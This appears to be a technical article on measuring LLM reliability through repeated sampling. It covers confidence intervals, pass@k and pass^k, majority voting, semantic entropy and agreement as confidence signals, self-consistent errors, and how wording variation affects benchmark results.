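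Steady answers make this problem easy to overlook. If a model always gets the same 12 of the 15 problems in an AIME mathematics paper right and the other 3 wrong, it scores 80% on every run. The 95% Wilson interval for that score is 55% to 93%, and further runs will never narrow it, even though the identical scores look very precise.

The Wilson formula assumes one graded answer per question. For groups of related questions, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, where θ is the overall accuracy and d is estimated from the data. In their simulations of grouped questions, only this method reached the intended coverage at every size. Repeated answers to one question also form a group, and setting d = 1 gives the same distribution that Wang fitted to success rates. The method should therefore suit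 repeated sampling well.

### Votes and retries

All of this concerns the average score of single answers. Users can also combine several answers from a model, and then two models with the same average score may perform very differently.

Majority voting takes the answer that more than half of the samples give. For a question with success rate q, a majority vote over three samples is correct with probability 3q² − 2q³. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − q)^k, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed, is q^k. Each benchmark score is an average over questions, so it depends on how success rates are spread across questions. The table compares three models that each have 60% accuracy.

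| Model | Three votes | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 60% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Success rates follow Beta(0.6, 0.4) | 60.8% | 83.2% | 34.4% |
| Success rate of 0.6 on every question | 64.8% | 99.0% | 7.8% |

Which model is best depends on the job. Pass@k matters when correct answers can be identified, for example with a proof checker or software tests. Wang compares a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half with one that solves each problem in a tenth of its attempts. The first model is five times as accurate, but with a reliable checker and enough attempts, the second solves everything while the first stays at 50%. Pass^k matters when each failure has serious consequences and nobody is checking the answers.

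Real agents fall between the extremes, and their results are often steadier than the Beta curve predicts. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 repaired 63.5% of the programs in a single attempt, 76.2% in at least one of five attempts, and 49.1% in all five. Given the single-attempt rate, the Beta curve predicts 85.6% for at least one of five and 38.4% for all five, so retries helped less than predicted and successes repeated more often.

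Models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how steadily they succeed. In *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), eleven models each filled in 45 audit documents eight times. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both succeeded in 29% of attempts, and each completed 58% of the documents at least once. But GLM-5.2 got 16% of the documents right all eight times, while Kimi K3 did so for none. Among the documents each model completed at least once, Kimi K3 therefore succeeded in about half its attempts, while GLM-5.2 succeeded every time on some and in about a third of its attempts on the rest.

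On the same benchmark, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 44% of attempts and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 28%, but Gemini succeeded in all eight attempts on 8 of the 45 documents (18%), compared with 6 (13%) for GPT-6 Astra. That difference of two documents could be chance. The difference between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 7 documents against 0, is harder to dismiss as chance.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or granting access to software, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and Kimi K3 in 57.4%, a gap of 9 points. Claude Opus 5 completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times, while Kimi K3 did so for 17.6%, a gap of 30 points. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% all 20 times.

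Estimating these quantities takes some care. The obvious approach is to measure the success rate and raise it to the power k, but this overstates pass^k. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten on the car-wash riddle, and 0.7⁵ is 16.8%. The usual estimate instead counts the ways of choosing five of the ten recorded answers. There are 252, of which 21 contain only correct answers, which gives 8.3%. For n attempts with c successes, the estimates are

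$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass\^{}}k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k items from n. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, they are valid only if earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones. An agent that edits a shared database breaks this rule unless the evaluator resets the database each time.

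### What two answers per question reveal

Making twenty attempts per task is expensive. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) works out how much an evaluator can learn from two. The method needs questions with known correct answers and two independent model answers to each.

The share of all answers that are right estimates p. The share of questions on which both answers are right, here called r, estimates E[q²], because two independent answers to the same question are both right with probability q². These two numbers are enough to split the variance. Liu expresses the result as the correlation between the grades of two answers to the same question:

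$$\rho = \frac{r - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The numerator of ρ is the variance between questions and the denominator is the total variance, so ρ is also the share of the variance that extra samples can't reduce. For the perfectly steady model with 60% accuracy, r is 0.6 and ρ is 1. For the model with a success rate of 0.6 on every question, r is 0.36 and ρ is 0. Any model whose success rates follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution has a ρ of one half.

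Evaluators can sometimes calculate ρ from published results. On the office tasks of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same accuracy, 66.5% and 65.4%, but their standard errors over 20 attempts were 1.91 and 1.63 points. From these figures, the standard-error formula gives a ρ of about 0.82 for Opus 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.4. Opus 5 has the larger standard error but is the steadier model. Two runs of it would differ in outcome on about 8% of the tasks, compared with about 19% for two runs of GPT-5.4.

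Evaluators who have more than two answers per question need to correct the variance of the measured success rates, because sampling noise inflates it. Even if a model's true success rate is 0.6 on every question, ten samples will give 0.5 on some and 0.7 on others. Evaluators can correct for this by subtracting the average of $\hat q(1-\hat q)/(K-1)$ from the variance, where $\hat q$ is the measured rate and $K$ is the number of answers per question. In a test on MATH500 with five samples per question, Wang found that estimates of the between-question variance in paired comparisons were off by about 70% without this correction, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

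Liu mainly wants to know whether voting improves accuracy. Accuracy after three votes is 3E[q²] − 2E[q³], and pairs of answers don't determine E[q³]. But each question's success rate q lies between 0 and 1, which limits the values E[q³] can take. Let b = p(1 − ρ). The quantity (1 − q)(q − b)² is never negative, and averaging it over the questions gives the largest possible E[q³], and so the lowest possible accuracy after voting.

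That worst case is easy to picture. The model is always right on some questions and has the same success rate, b, on all the others. Three votes help on those others if b is above one half. Pairs of answers therefore guarantee a gain exactly when p(1 − ρ) > ½, or

$$\rho < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

For the condition to hold, pairs of answers with exactly one right must be more than twice as common as pairs with none right. This requires ρ to be below 0.17 at 60% accuracy and below 0.44 at 90%. A model that follows the Beta curve has a ρ of one half, so it never meets the condition. Voting can still help when the condition isn't met. Three votes would raise this model's accuracy from 60% to 60.8%.

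Two answers per example are also enough to limit how much majority voting could change accuracy. Voting among three answers can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which one answer in a pair is right and the other is wrong. Liu tested this with three small open models on two yes-or-no tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question and whether two questions are duplicates, using 8,192 examples per task. On the first task, Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.2 was right 84% of the time, and its two answers disagreed on 51 examples. After allowing for sampling error and for the choice among 18 settings, three votes could add at most 0.46 percentage points. The gain estimated from five recorded answers per example was 0.01 points.

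Voting can improve accuracy more when a model's answers are less correlated, but that doesn't make lower correlation desirable. When Liu raised the temperature of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.2 to 2 on the duplicate questions, ρ fell from 0.87 to 0.23, and the gain from five votes rose from zero to 2.6 points. But single-answer accuracy fell by about 5 points, so the model did worse with five votes at the high temperature than with one answer at the low temperature. Voting can also change how models rank. On the other task, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2 trailed Llama at 0.2 by 0.9 points with one answer but led by 1.0 after five votes.

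In two further tests on fresh examples, Liu used pairs of answers to predict the gain from voting over three answers, then collected a third answer to check. For Llama on longer duplicate questions, 2,310 pairs had one right answer and 966 had none. The method guaranteed a gain of at least 0.7 points after allowing for sampling error, and the observed gain was 3.2. For Phi-4-mini, which received a randomly chosen wording of the task on each call, the guarantee was again 0.7 points and the observed gain was 4.7. But asking Phi-4-mini once, with one direct wording, gave 84.3% on the same examples, against 81.2% for three votes over the random wordings. Much of the gain from voting there was accuracy that the random wordings had taken away.

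The method applies only to decisions with two possible answers, or to questions where success means that more than half of the samples are right. When wrong answers can differ from each other, the most common answer may be right with less than half of the votes, so the lower limit on accuracy still holds but the upper one doesn't. The two answers must also be independent. To test this, Liu stored each answer and returned it three times. The first two answers then always agreed, so the method predicted no gain, and this prediction was off by up to 0.8 points.

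Two answers per problem also don't determine how voting will affect accuracy. Even with p and ρ known exactly, accuracy after three votes can vary by up to 12.5 points between models that fit them, and the range for very large numbers of votes can be much wider. Sampling error widens these ranges on small benchmarks. On 496 school mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B was right about 92% of the time and gained 0.4 points from three votes and 0.85 from nine, but its first two answers to each problem were not enough to tell whether voting would help or hurt.

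## Agreement between samples as a measure of confidence

Computing a benchmark score requires an answer key. People who ask a model real questions rarely have one, but they can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Some systems treat that agreement as a measure of confidence and use it to decide which answers to accept, which to withhold and which questions to pass to a stronger model.

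### From samples to a score

The method has three steps. The evaluator draws K answers to the same prompt with sampling on, sorts them into groups that share a meaning, and computes a number from the sizes of the groups. The simplest number is agreement, the share of answers in the largest group. Semantic entropy uses all the groups:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. Agreement is 0.7, and the semantic entropy is

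$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or 2.30. Groups of 7 and 3 also have an agreement of 0.7, but their entropy is only 0.61 because the minority answers are all the same. The maximum depends on K, so *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by ln K to make results with different numbers of samples comparable. The 7, 2 and 1 example then scores 0.35 out of 1.

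The hard part is sorting answers by meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" means the same as a full sentence, though the word alone implies nothing about France. They used GPT-3.5 to make these judgments, comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group. The rule can be too strict when answers differ in detail. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the method split the answers and reported uncertainty where there was probably none.

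Sampling several answers began as a way to raise accuracy. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common final answer. Other researchers then used agreement between samples as a confidence score. Farquhar and colleagues aimed more narrowly to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, a model may correctly name KRAS G12C in one sample and then name KRAS G12D in the next.

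### How well agreement predicts correctness

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. They drew ten answers per question at temperature 1 and graded a separate answer drawn at 0.1. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, so most of the improvement came from counting meanings instead of strings.

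The researchers also adapted the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, and the researchers extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the entropy of those answers and the original claim taken together. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

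SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, provides a more direct test. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked four OpenAI models each question 100 times at temperature 1 and checked whether the most common answer was right. For every model, the more often that answer appeared, the more likely it was to be right. For o1-preview, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal, so an answer that came up in 60 of 100 samples was right about 60% of the time. The other models were less well calibrated.

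The test grouped answers by exact text, which splits answers with the same meaning and makes overconfidence look smaller. The choice of questions has the opposite effect, because the question writers kept only those that at least one of four responses from OpenAI models had got wrong. That removed many easy questions, which tend to produce unanimous correct answers, so unanimous answers to ordinary questions are probably right more often than on SimpleQA.

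Results on more recent models are mixed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tested models in the GPT-4.1 family with 50 samples per question. On GPQA's science questions, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for none, was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA and between 0.31 and 0.59 for the three GPT-4.1 models on AIME's mathematics problems.

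In most of these runs, the models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, its error rate at high agreement fell from 39% to 28%. A smaller check on Claude models, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions, gave similar results. Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. Opus was right on only 58% of the questions overall, well below what such models usually score on GPQA, so the questions or the set-up were probably unusually hard. Some answers in the key may also be wrong.

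The type of question matters too. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew 32 answers per question from seven open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.804 on trivia but only 0.663 on open-ended questions from MMLU, many of which need reasoning as well as recall.

Agreement is more dependable for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, a rule that stopped once the answers had reached a consensus used 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate. When agreement is high, more samples are unlikely to change the majority answer, whether or not it is right.

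### What a finite sample can establish

If an answer has probability p, the chance that K independent samples all give it is $p^K$. For ten samples, this chance is below 5% whenever p is below 0.74. Ten identical answers therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the answer's probability is at least 74%. For K identical answers, the lower limit is $0.05^{1/K}$.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the probability of an answer that never appears in K samples, even if the other answers vary. At 95% confidence, the limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/K}$, or about 3/K when K is large.

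| Samples | If all are identical, the answer's probability is at least | An answer that never appears has a probability of at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 50 | 94% | 6% |
| 100 | 97% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

Even in the last row, a harmful answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples could have a probability of 0.3%, which would produce about 3,000 such answers in a million requests.

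These limits are worst cases. On a typical question the probability is closer to 1, because success rates cluster near 0 and 1. For a model with 50% accuracy whose success rates follow the Beta curve from earlier sections, ten correct answers in a row imply a 95% chance that the next one is also correct. The limits also assume independent samples from one fixed prompt.

A measured entropy of zero therefore does not prove that the true entropy is zero. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The true entropy is 0.33 nats, but ten samples will all be the same about 35% of the time, and the measured entropy will then be 0. Ten identical answers are compatible with a true entropy of up to 0.57 nats if only two answers are possible, and more if there are others.

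Estimating entropy from counts gives too low a value on average. With ten samples, the estimate can't exceed 2.30 nats, even for a model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 answers and so has an entropy of 6.9 nats. Farquhar and colleagues' main version weights each group by the probabilities of its texts instead of by counts. It also gives zero whenever all the samples fall into one group, even if the model could have given other answers, because it rescales the weights of the observed groups to add up to 1.

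### Why unanimous answers can be wrong

More samples would fix the problems in the previous section, but entropy still wouldn't measure whether the answers are correct. It depends only on the sizes of the groups, so it is the same whichever group is correct. Claude Opus 4.6's ten right answers to the car-wash riddle and GPT-5.2's ten wrong ones both have a semantic entropy of 0.

Agreement predicts correctness only when a model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones. A model might be right on 70% of questions and unanimous on 90% of those. If it is also unanimous on 20% of the questions it gets wrong, a unanimous answer is right 91% of the time. If it is instead unanimous on 70% of the questions it gets wrong, with nothing else changed, the figure falls to 75%. For the same reason, when Huang and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models, agreement between samples did little better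 than chance at separating right from wrong among the models' most confident answers.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common self-consistent errors are in models of different sizes. They counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all gave the same wrong answer, even if the wording differed. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models got larger. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of errors.

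TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions chosen because many people answer them with a common misconception. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on it with five samples per question and reported an AUROC of 0.58. The average entropy was 0.115 for incorrect answers and 0.060 for correct ones. If one answer in five differed in meaning from the rest, the entropy would be 0.50, so the samples must usually have agreed in both groups.

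Simple classifiers that read the network's internal states did much better than semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92, but the comparison is not quite fair. The researchers gave the classifiers one correct and one incorrect written answer to each question, and trained them on labelled examples of the same kind. Semantic entropy used no labels and was computed from the model's own answers. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, a similar detector's AUROC fell from 0.957 on supplied answers to 0.688 on answers the model had generated itself.

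### Looking at logits instead of probabilities

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, tried to tell right answers from wrong ones when all the samples agree. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 24 and 20 give the same probabilities as logits of 4 and 0. Any measure based on probabilities therefore ignores how high the logits are overall. Earlier research had found that networks tend to produce higher logits for inputs that resemble their training data. Ma and colleagues suggest, on this basis, that low logits indicate that the model has seen little of a subject, even when one answer dominates.

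The method samples and groups answers in the usual way. For each answer, it takes the logit of every token the model chose, reverses the sign, and averages the results. A group's energy is the sum of its answers' averages divided by the total number of samples, and lower energy means more confidence.

Semantic energy outperformed semantic entropy in tests of Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and a Chinese version of SimpleQA. Over all questions, AUROC was 0.70–0.77 with semantic entropy and 0.75–0.81 with semantic energy. On questions where every sample had the same meaning, semantic entropy is always 0, so its AUROC is 0.5, while semantic energy reached 0.59–0.67.

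The same data show why a better measure of confidence is needed. Qwen3-8B was wrong in 44% of its unanimous answers to the Chinese questions and 25% of those on TriviaQA. For ERNIE, the rates were 23% and 14%.

An AUROC of 0.67 is still weak, and the only baseline was semantic entropy, which can't distinguish one unanimous answer from another. The experiment therefore doesn't show that logits are better than ordinary token probabilities, which can also differ between two unanimous answers.

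The theory also has a gap, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The training loss is computed from probabilities, which don't change when all the logits rise by the same amount. The loss therefore doesn't make the logits' overall level track familiarity, and any link between the two must be a side effect of how developers initialize and regularize the network.

### Other signals and the access they need

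Tan and colleagues compared several confidence signals on errors that varied between samples and on self-consistent errors. They used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, a set of trivia questions and a set of science questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs. The classifiers in the last two rows were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

| Signal | Access needed | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
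|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several answers as text | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities for the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | Probability of the token "True" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on internal states | Internal states and labelled examples | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Classifiers on two models' states | The same for both models | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

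Semantic entropy does poorly on self-consistent errors largely because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for being unanimous. The errors therefore have an entropy of zero, so semantic entropy can never rate them as less certain than correct answers. Tan and colleagues didn't use the other signals to select the errors, but those signals all did worse on them too.

**Token probabilities** cost nothing extra when the provider reveals them. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* points out that they can in principle catch an answer that a model repeats despite giving it a low probability. This could happen when the answer can be worded in many ways, since each wording then has a low probability. But a correct answer can have a low probability for the same reason.

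Reasoning causes a different problem because the text before a model's answer has often already determined it. Althoubi cites work by Bahuguna (2026) on GPQA in which answers that differed from the majority still had a median margin of 20.5 nats, or odds of about 800 million to one, and were given with as much certainty as the majority answers. An evaluator still needs several chains of reasoning to see whether they lead to different answers.

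Comparisons between token probabilities and samples also go wrong if the settings differ. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model that chose option D with a token entropy of zero, although five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The paper's explanation is that the model was certain of its tokens but not of its answer. But when the answer is a single letter without reasoning, the token is the answer. Even if D had a probability of only 0.999, three of five samples would differ from D about once in 100 million sets of five. The entropy and the samples can't have come from the same distribution.

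Asking a model how confident it is needs the least access, because the reply can be ordinary text. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that models that stated higher confidence were right more often, but they consistently overstated it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared confidence signals for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence, and 0.19 for the probability the model assigned to "True", but with so few questions the differences could easily be chance.

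Stated confidence seems to follow token probabilities more closely than entropy. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B on 16 combinations of task and prompt, and stated confidence rose with token probability in 15. Its relation to the entropy over answer options was weaker and often the opposite of what would be expected, with higher stated confidence when probability was spread more evenly across the options.

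Instead of asking for a percentage, an evaluator can show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "True". With Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets, about as good as their internal-state method, but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA, which is no better than chance. A model that has learned a misconception will usually give "True" a high probability when asked about it.

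**Classifiers trained on internal states** can do better on misconceptions because their training examples are labelled for truth. They need access to the network, which outside users of commercial models don't have. The final-layer entropy that Huang and colleagues tested needs similar access but no labels.

These classifiers often fail on new kinds of questions. When Cho and colleagues trained them only on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other datasets, each model's average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models.

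Classifiers have the practical advantage of speed. Semantic entropy with 32 samples needs 32 full answers and up to 1,024 comparisons, while a classifier needs a single pass through the network. In the experiments by Phillips and colleagues, classifiers trained on correctness labels reached an AUROC of 0.771 on trivia, slightly worse than semantic entropy, and 0.679 on the MMLU questions, slightly better than semantic entropy.

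Users who see only text can check an answer with less computation by asking once more with an altered prompt. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, tried this on an old GPT-3 model by starting its second answer with phrases such as "I am not sure but it could be". The model repeated 83% to 90% of its correct answers and 33% to 48% of its wrong ones, so repetition was informative but did not rule out error.

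### Agreement between different models

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This is why adding a second model's internal states improved detection in the table.

The choice of second model matters. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a classifier using the model's own states had an AUROC of 0.825. Using the states of Llama-3.1-70B as it processed the same answers raised this to 0.874, and combining the two gave 0.879. Nearly all of the improvement came from the larger model, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. The states of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model were slightly less useful than Qwen2.5-7B's own (0.813), but combining the two still raised the AUROC to 0.845. Even a weaker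 model can therefore improve the classifier if its errors are different.

Errors overlap more on GPQA. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong (71%), whereas their general preferences among the options would predict 38%. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12 (50%), against a predicted 27%, but that difference could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 and the three Claude models were all wrong on the same six of the 46 questions tested. On one of those six, all four chose D where the answer key had B, so the key may be wrong.

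These results are consistent with the 9.6% figure, because GPQA offers only three wrong options, while an open question allows many. The GPQA comparison also leaves out every question that one of the models got right, and the 9.6% includes them. Still, *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) lists shared training text, shared benchmarks, synthetic data and distillation as reasons models make the same mistakes.

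Chen and colleagues also prove that agreement alone can't establish what share of items truly belong in the "yes" category of a yes-or-no labeling task. Suppose several models label online comments as toxic or harmless, and they unanimously call 60% of the comments toxic. Without further assumptions, the true share of toxic comments could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the models might be responding to something unrelated to toxicity. Toxic and harmless comments would then receive the same mix of labels, and the observed labels would fit any true share. Adding models or repeating prompts doesn't help. Assuming that toxic comments are labeled toxic at least as often as harmless ones doesn't help either, because the two rates could still be equal.

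Hand-labelling a sample of the comments helps bound the share that are toxic. If the sample shows that at least 90% of the 60% unanimously called toxic really are toxic, then at least 0.9 × 60% = 54% of all the comments are toxic. If at least 95% of the 40% unanimously called harmless really are harmless, then at most 1 − 0.95 × 40% = 62% are toxic. An evaluator can use the same kind of check to turn one model's agreement into a confidence score, by measuring how often its unanimous answers are right on a few hundred labelled questions and applying that rate to new questions of the same kind. The rate may not hold for other subjects or after the model changes.

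## Asking the same question in other words

Repeated sampling estimates a model's answer distribution for one exact prompt. People word the same question differently, and each wording has its own answer distribution. A model can be near-deterministic on two wordings and still give a different answer to each, so an evaluator can't infer from a hundred identical answers to one wording how the model would answer another.

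Benchmark scores hide much of this variation. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks and ran 13 models on them with greedy decoding. On the misconception questions of TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% with the original wordings and 52.7% when the researchers took its most common result across all the wordings of each question. The two results differed on 16.5% of the questions, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

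### Success across wordings

The same researchers developed this into a measure in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They define the accessibility of a question as the probability that a model succeeds on a randomly chosen wording of it. If $q_f$ is the success rate on wording $f$, accessibility is the average over all reasonable wordings:

$$A = E_f[q_f]$$

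Nobody can list all the reasonable wordings of a question, so A is estimated as the share of a finite set of wordings that the model answers correctly.

Rewording a question may change its meaning, and the model would then not be at fault for answering differently. Much of the study's design addresses this problem. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the new wordings, following cues such as reordering the clauses or using a more casual tone. The researchers discarded any version that shared more than 80% of its words with the original. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the rest meant the same as the original, and a smaller model checked that the two versions implied each other. In the earlier study, GPT-4.1 mini had judged its own rewordings. Five annotators reviewed 1,072 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 97% to 98% of them.

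Between 18 and 21 models answered the questions in each of six benchmarks, with at least five wordings per question and greedy decoding. The table gives the median across models.

| Benchmark | Right on the original wording | Right on every wording | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
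| BFCL (tool use) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |

The last two columns probably exaggerate the effect of wording, because a single odd result is enough to move a question out of the "every wording" column. TruthfulQA questions had a median of nine wordings. If 2% of the rewordings changed the meaning, as the annotators' judgments suggest, about 15% of those questions would include at least one faulty version. Numerical noise adds to the problem. When the researchers reran four models on the same GSM8K wordings with greedy decoding, the estimated accessibility changed for 5.5% to 11.6% of the questions.

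### Seven wordings, five samples each

A smaller experiment separates the effects of wording and sampling. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B answered 402 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. Faghih and colleagues counted how often one answer in a pair was right and the other wrong.

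In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to two wordings of a question disagreed more often than two answers to the same wording. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which got only about 1% of the questions right, leaving little room for disagreement. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, answers disagreed 17.2% of the time with different wordings and 6.6% of the time with the same wording.

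These two rates are enough to split the variation in a model's results on a question. Two answers to wording $f$ disagree with probability $2q_f(1-q_f)$. Two answers to independently chosen wordings disagree with probability $2A(1-A)$. Averaging the same-wording rate over wordings and subtracting it from the other gives

$$2A(1-A) - E_f[2q_f(1-q_f)] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}_f(q_f)$$

For Qwen3-8B, the variance due to wording is therefore (0.172 − 0.066)/2 = 0.053, and the variance due to sampling is 0.066/2 = 0.033. About 62% of the variation within a question comes from the wording, and sampling a single wording would miss it, however many samples were taken.

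Faulty rewordings are unlikely to explain this gap. If 2% of the wordings changed the meaning, about 4% of the pairs would contain one. Even if the answers in all of those pairs disagreed, that would explain only 4 of the 10.6 percentage points. The pairwise comparison is better evidence than the "every wording" column because one faulty rewording affects only a few of a question's pairs.

### Needing one success or needing all of them

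The pass@k and pass^k scores described earlier usually come from repeated attempts at one prompt. Faghih and colleagues define counterparts that use a new wording for each attempt:

$$\text{Access@}k = E[1-(1-A)^k], \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = E[A^k]$$

Access@5 is the probability that at least one of five wordings succeeds, and Reliable@5 is the probability that all five do. In the seven-wording experiment, spreading five attempts over five wordings instead of repeating one raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Both changes were statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations. Sampling a single prompt therefore tends to underestimate what a model can do for a user who is willing to rephrase, and to overestimate how reliably it serves users who word the same question differently.

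As with pass@k and pass^k, the two measures can rank a pair of models in opposite orders. Access@k favours a model that sometimes succeeds on many questions, while Reliable@k favours one that always succeeds on fewer. At k = 2, the two measures add up to twice the average accessibility, because $1-(1-A)^2+A^2 = 2A$. So if two models have the same average accessibility, the one with the higher Access@2 has a Reliable@2 that is lower by the same amount.

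For larger k, Faghih and colleagues prove a similar result using a curve that shows, for each threshold, the share of questions whose accessibility is at least that high. If two models have equal averages and their curves cross once, the model whose curve is higher at high thresholds scores at least as high on Reliable@k and no higher on Access@k, for every k.

GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-1.7B come close to this case on BFCL, which tests whether a model produces correct calls to software tools. Their average accessibility is nearly equal, but GPT-5.4 mini scores 9.6 points higher on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points lower on Access@5. Qwen3-1.7B would complete more of the requests if a checker caught failed calls, though it would need more attempts (an average of 1.92 per solvable request, against 1.50 for GPT-5.4 mini). GPT-5.4 mini is the safer choice when there is no checker.

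Among 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most 2 points, 53% ranked in opposite orders on Access@5 and Reliable@5. Averages this close make reversals mathematically likely, so the figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Only 11 of the pairs had gaps of more than 2 points on both measures.

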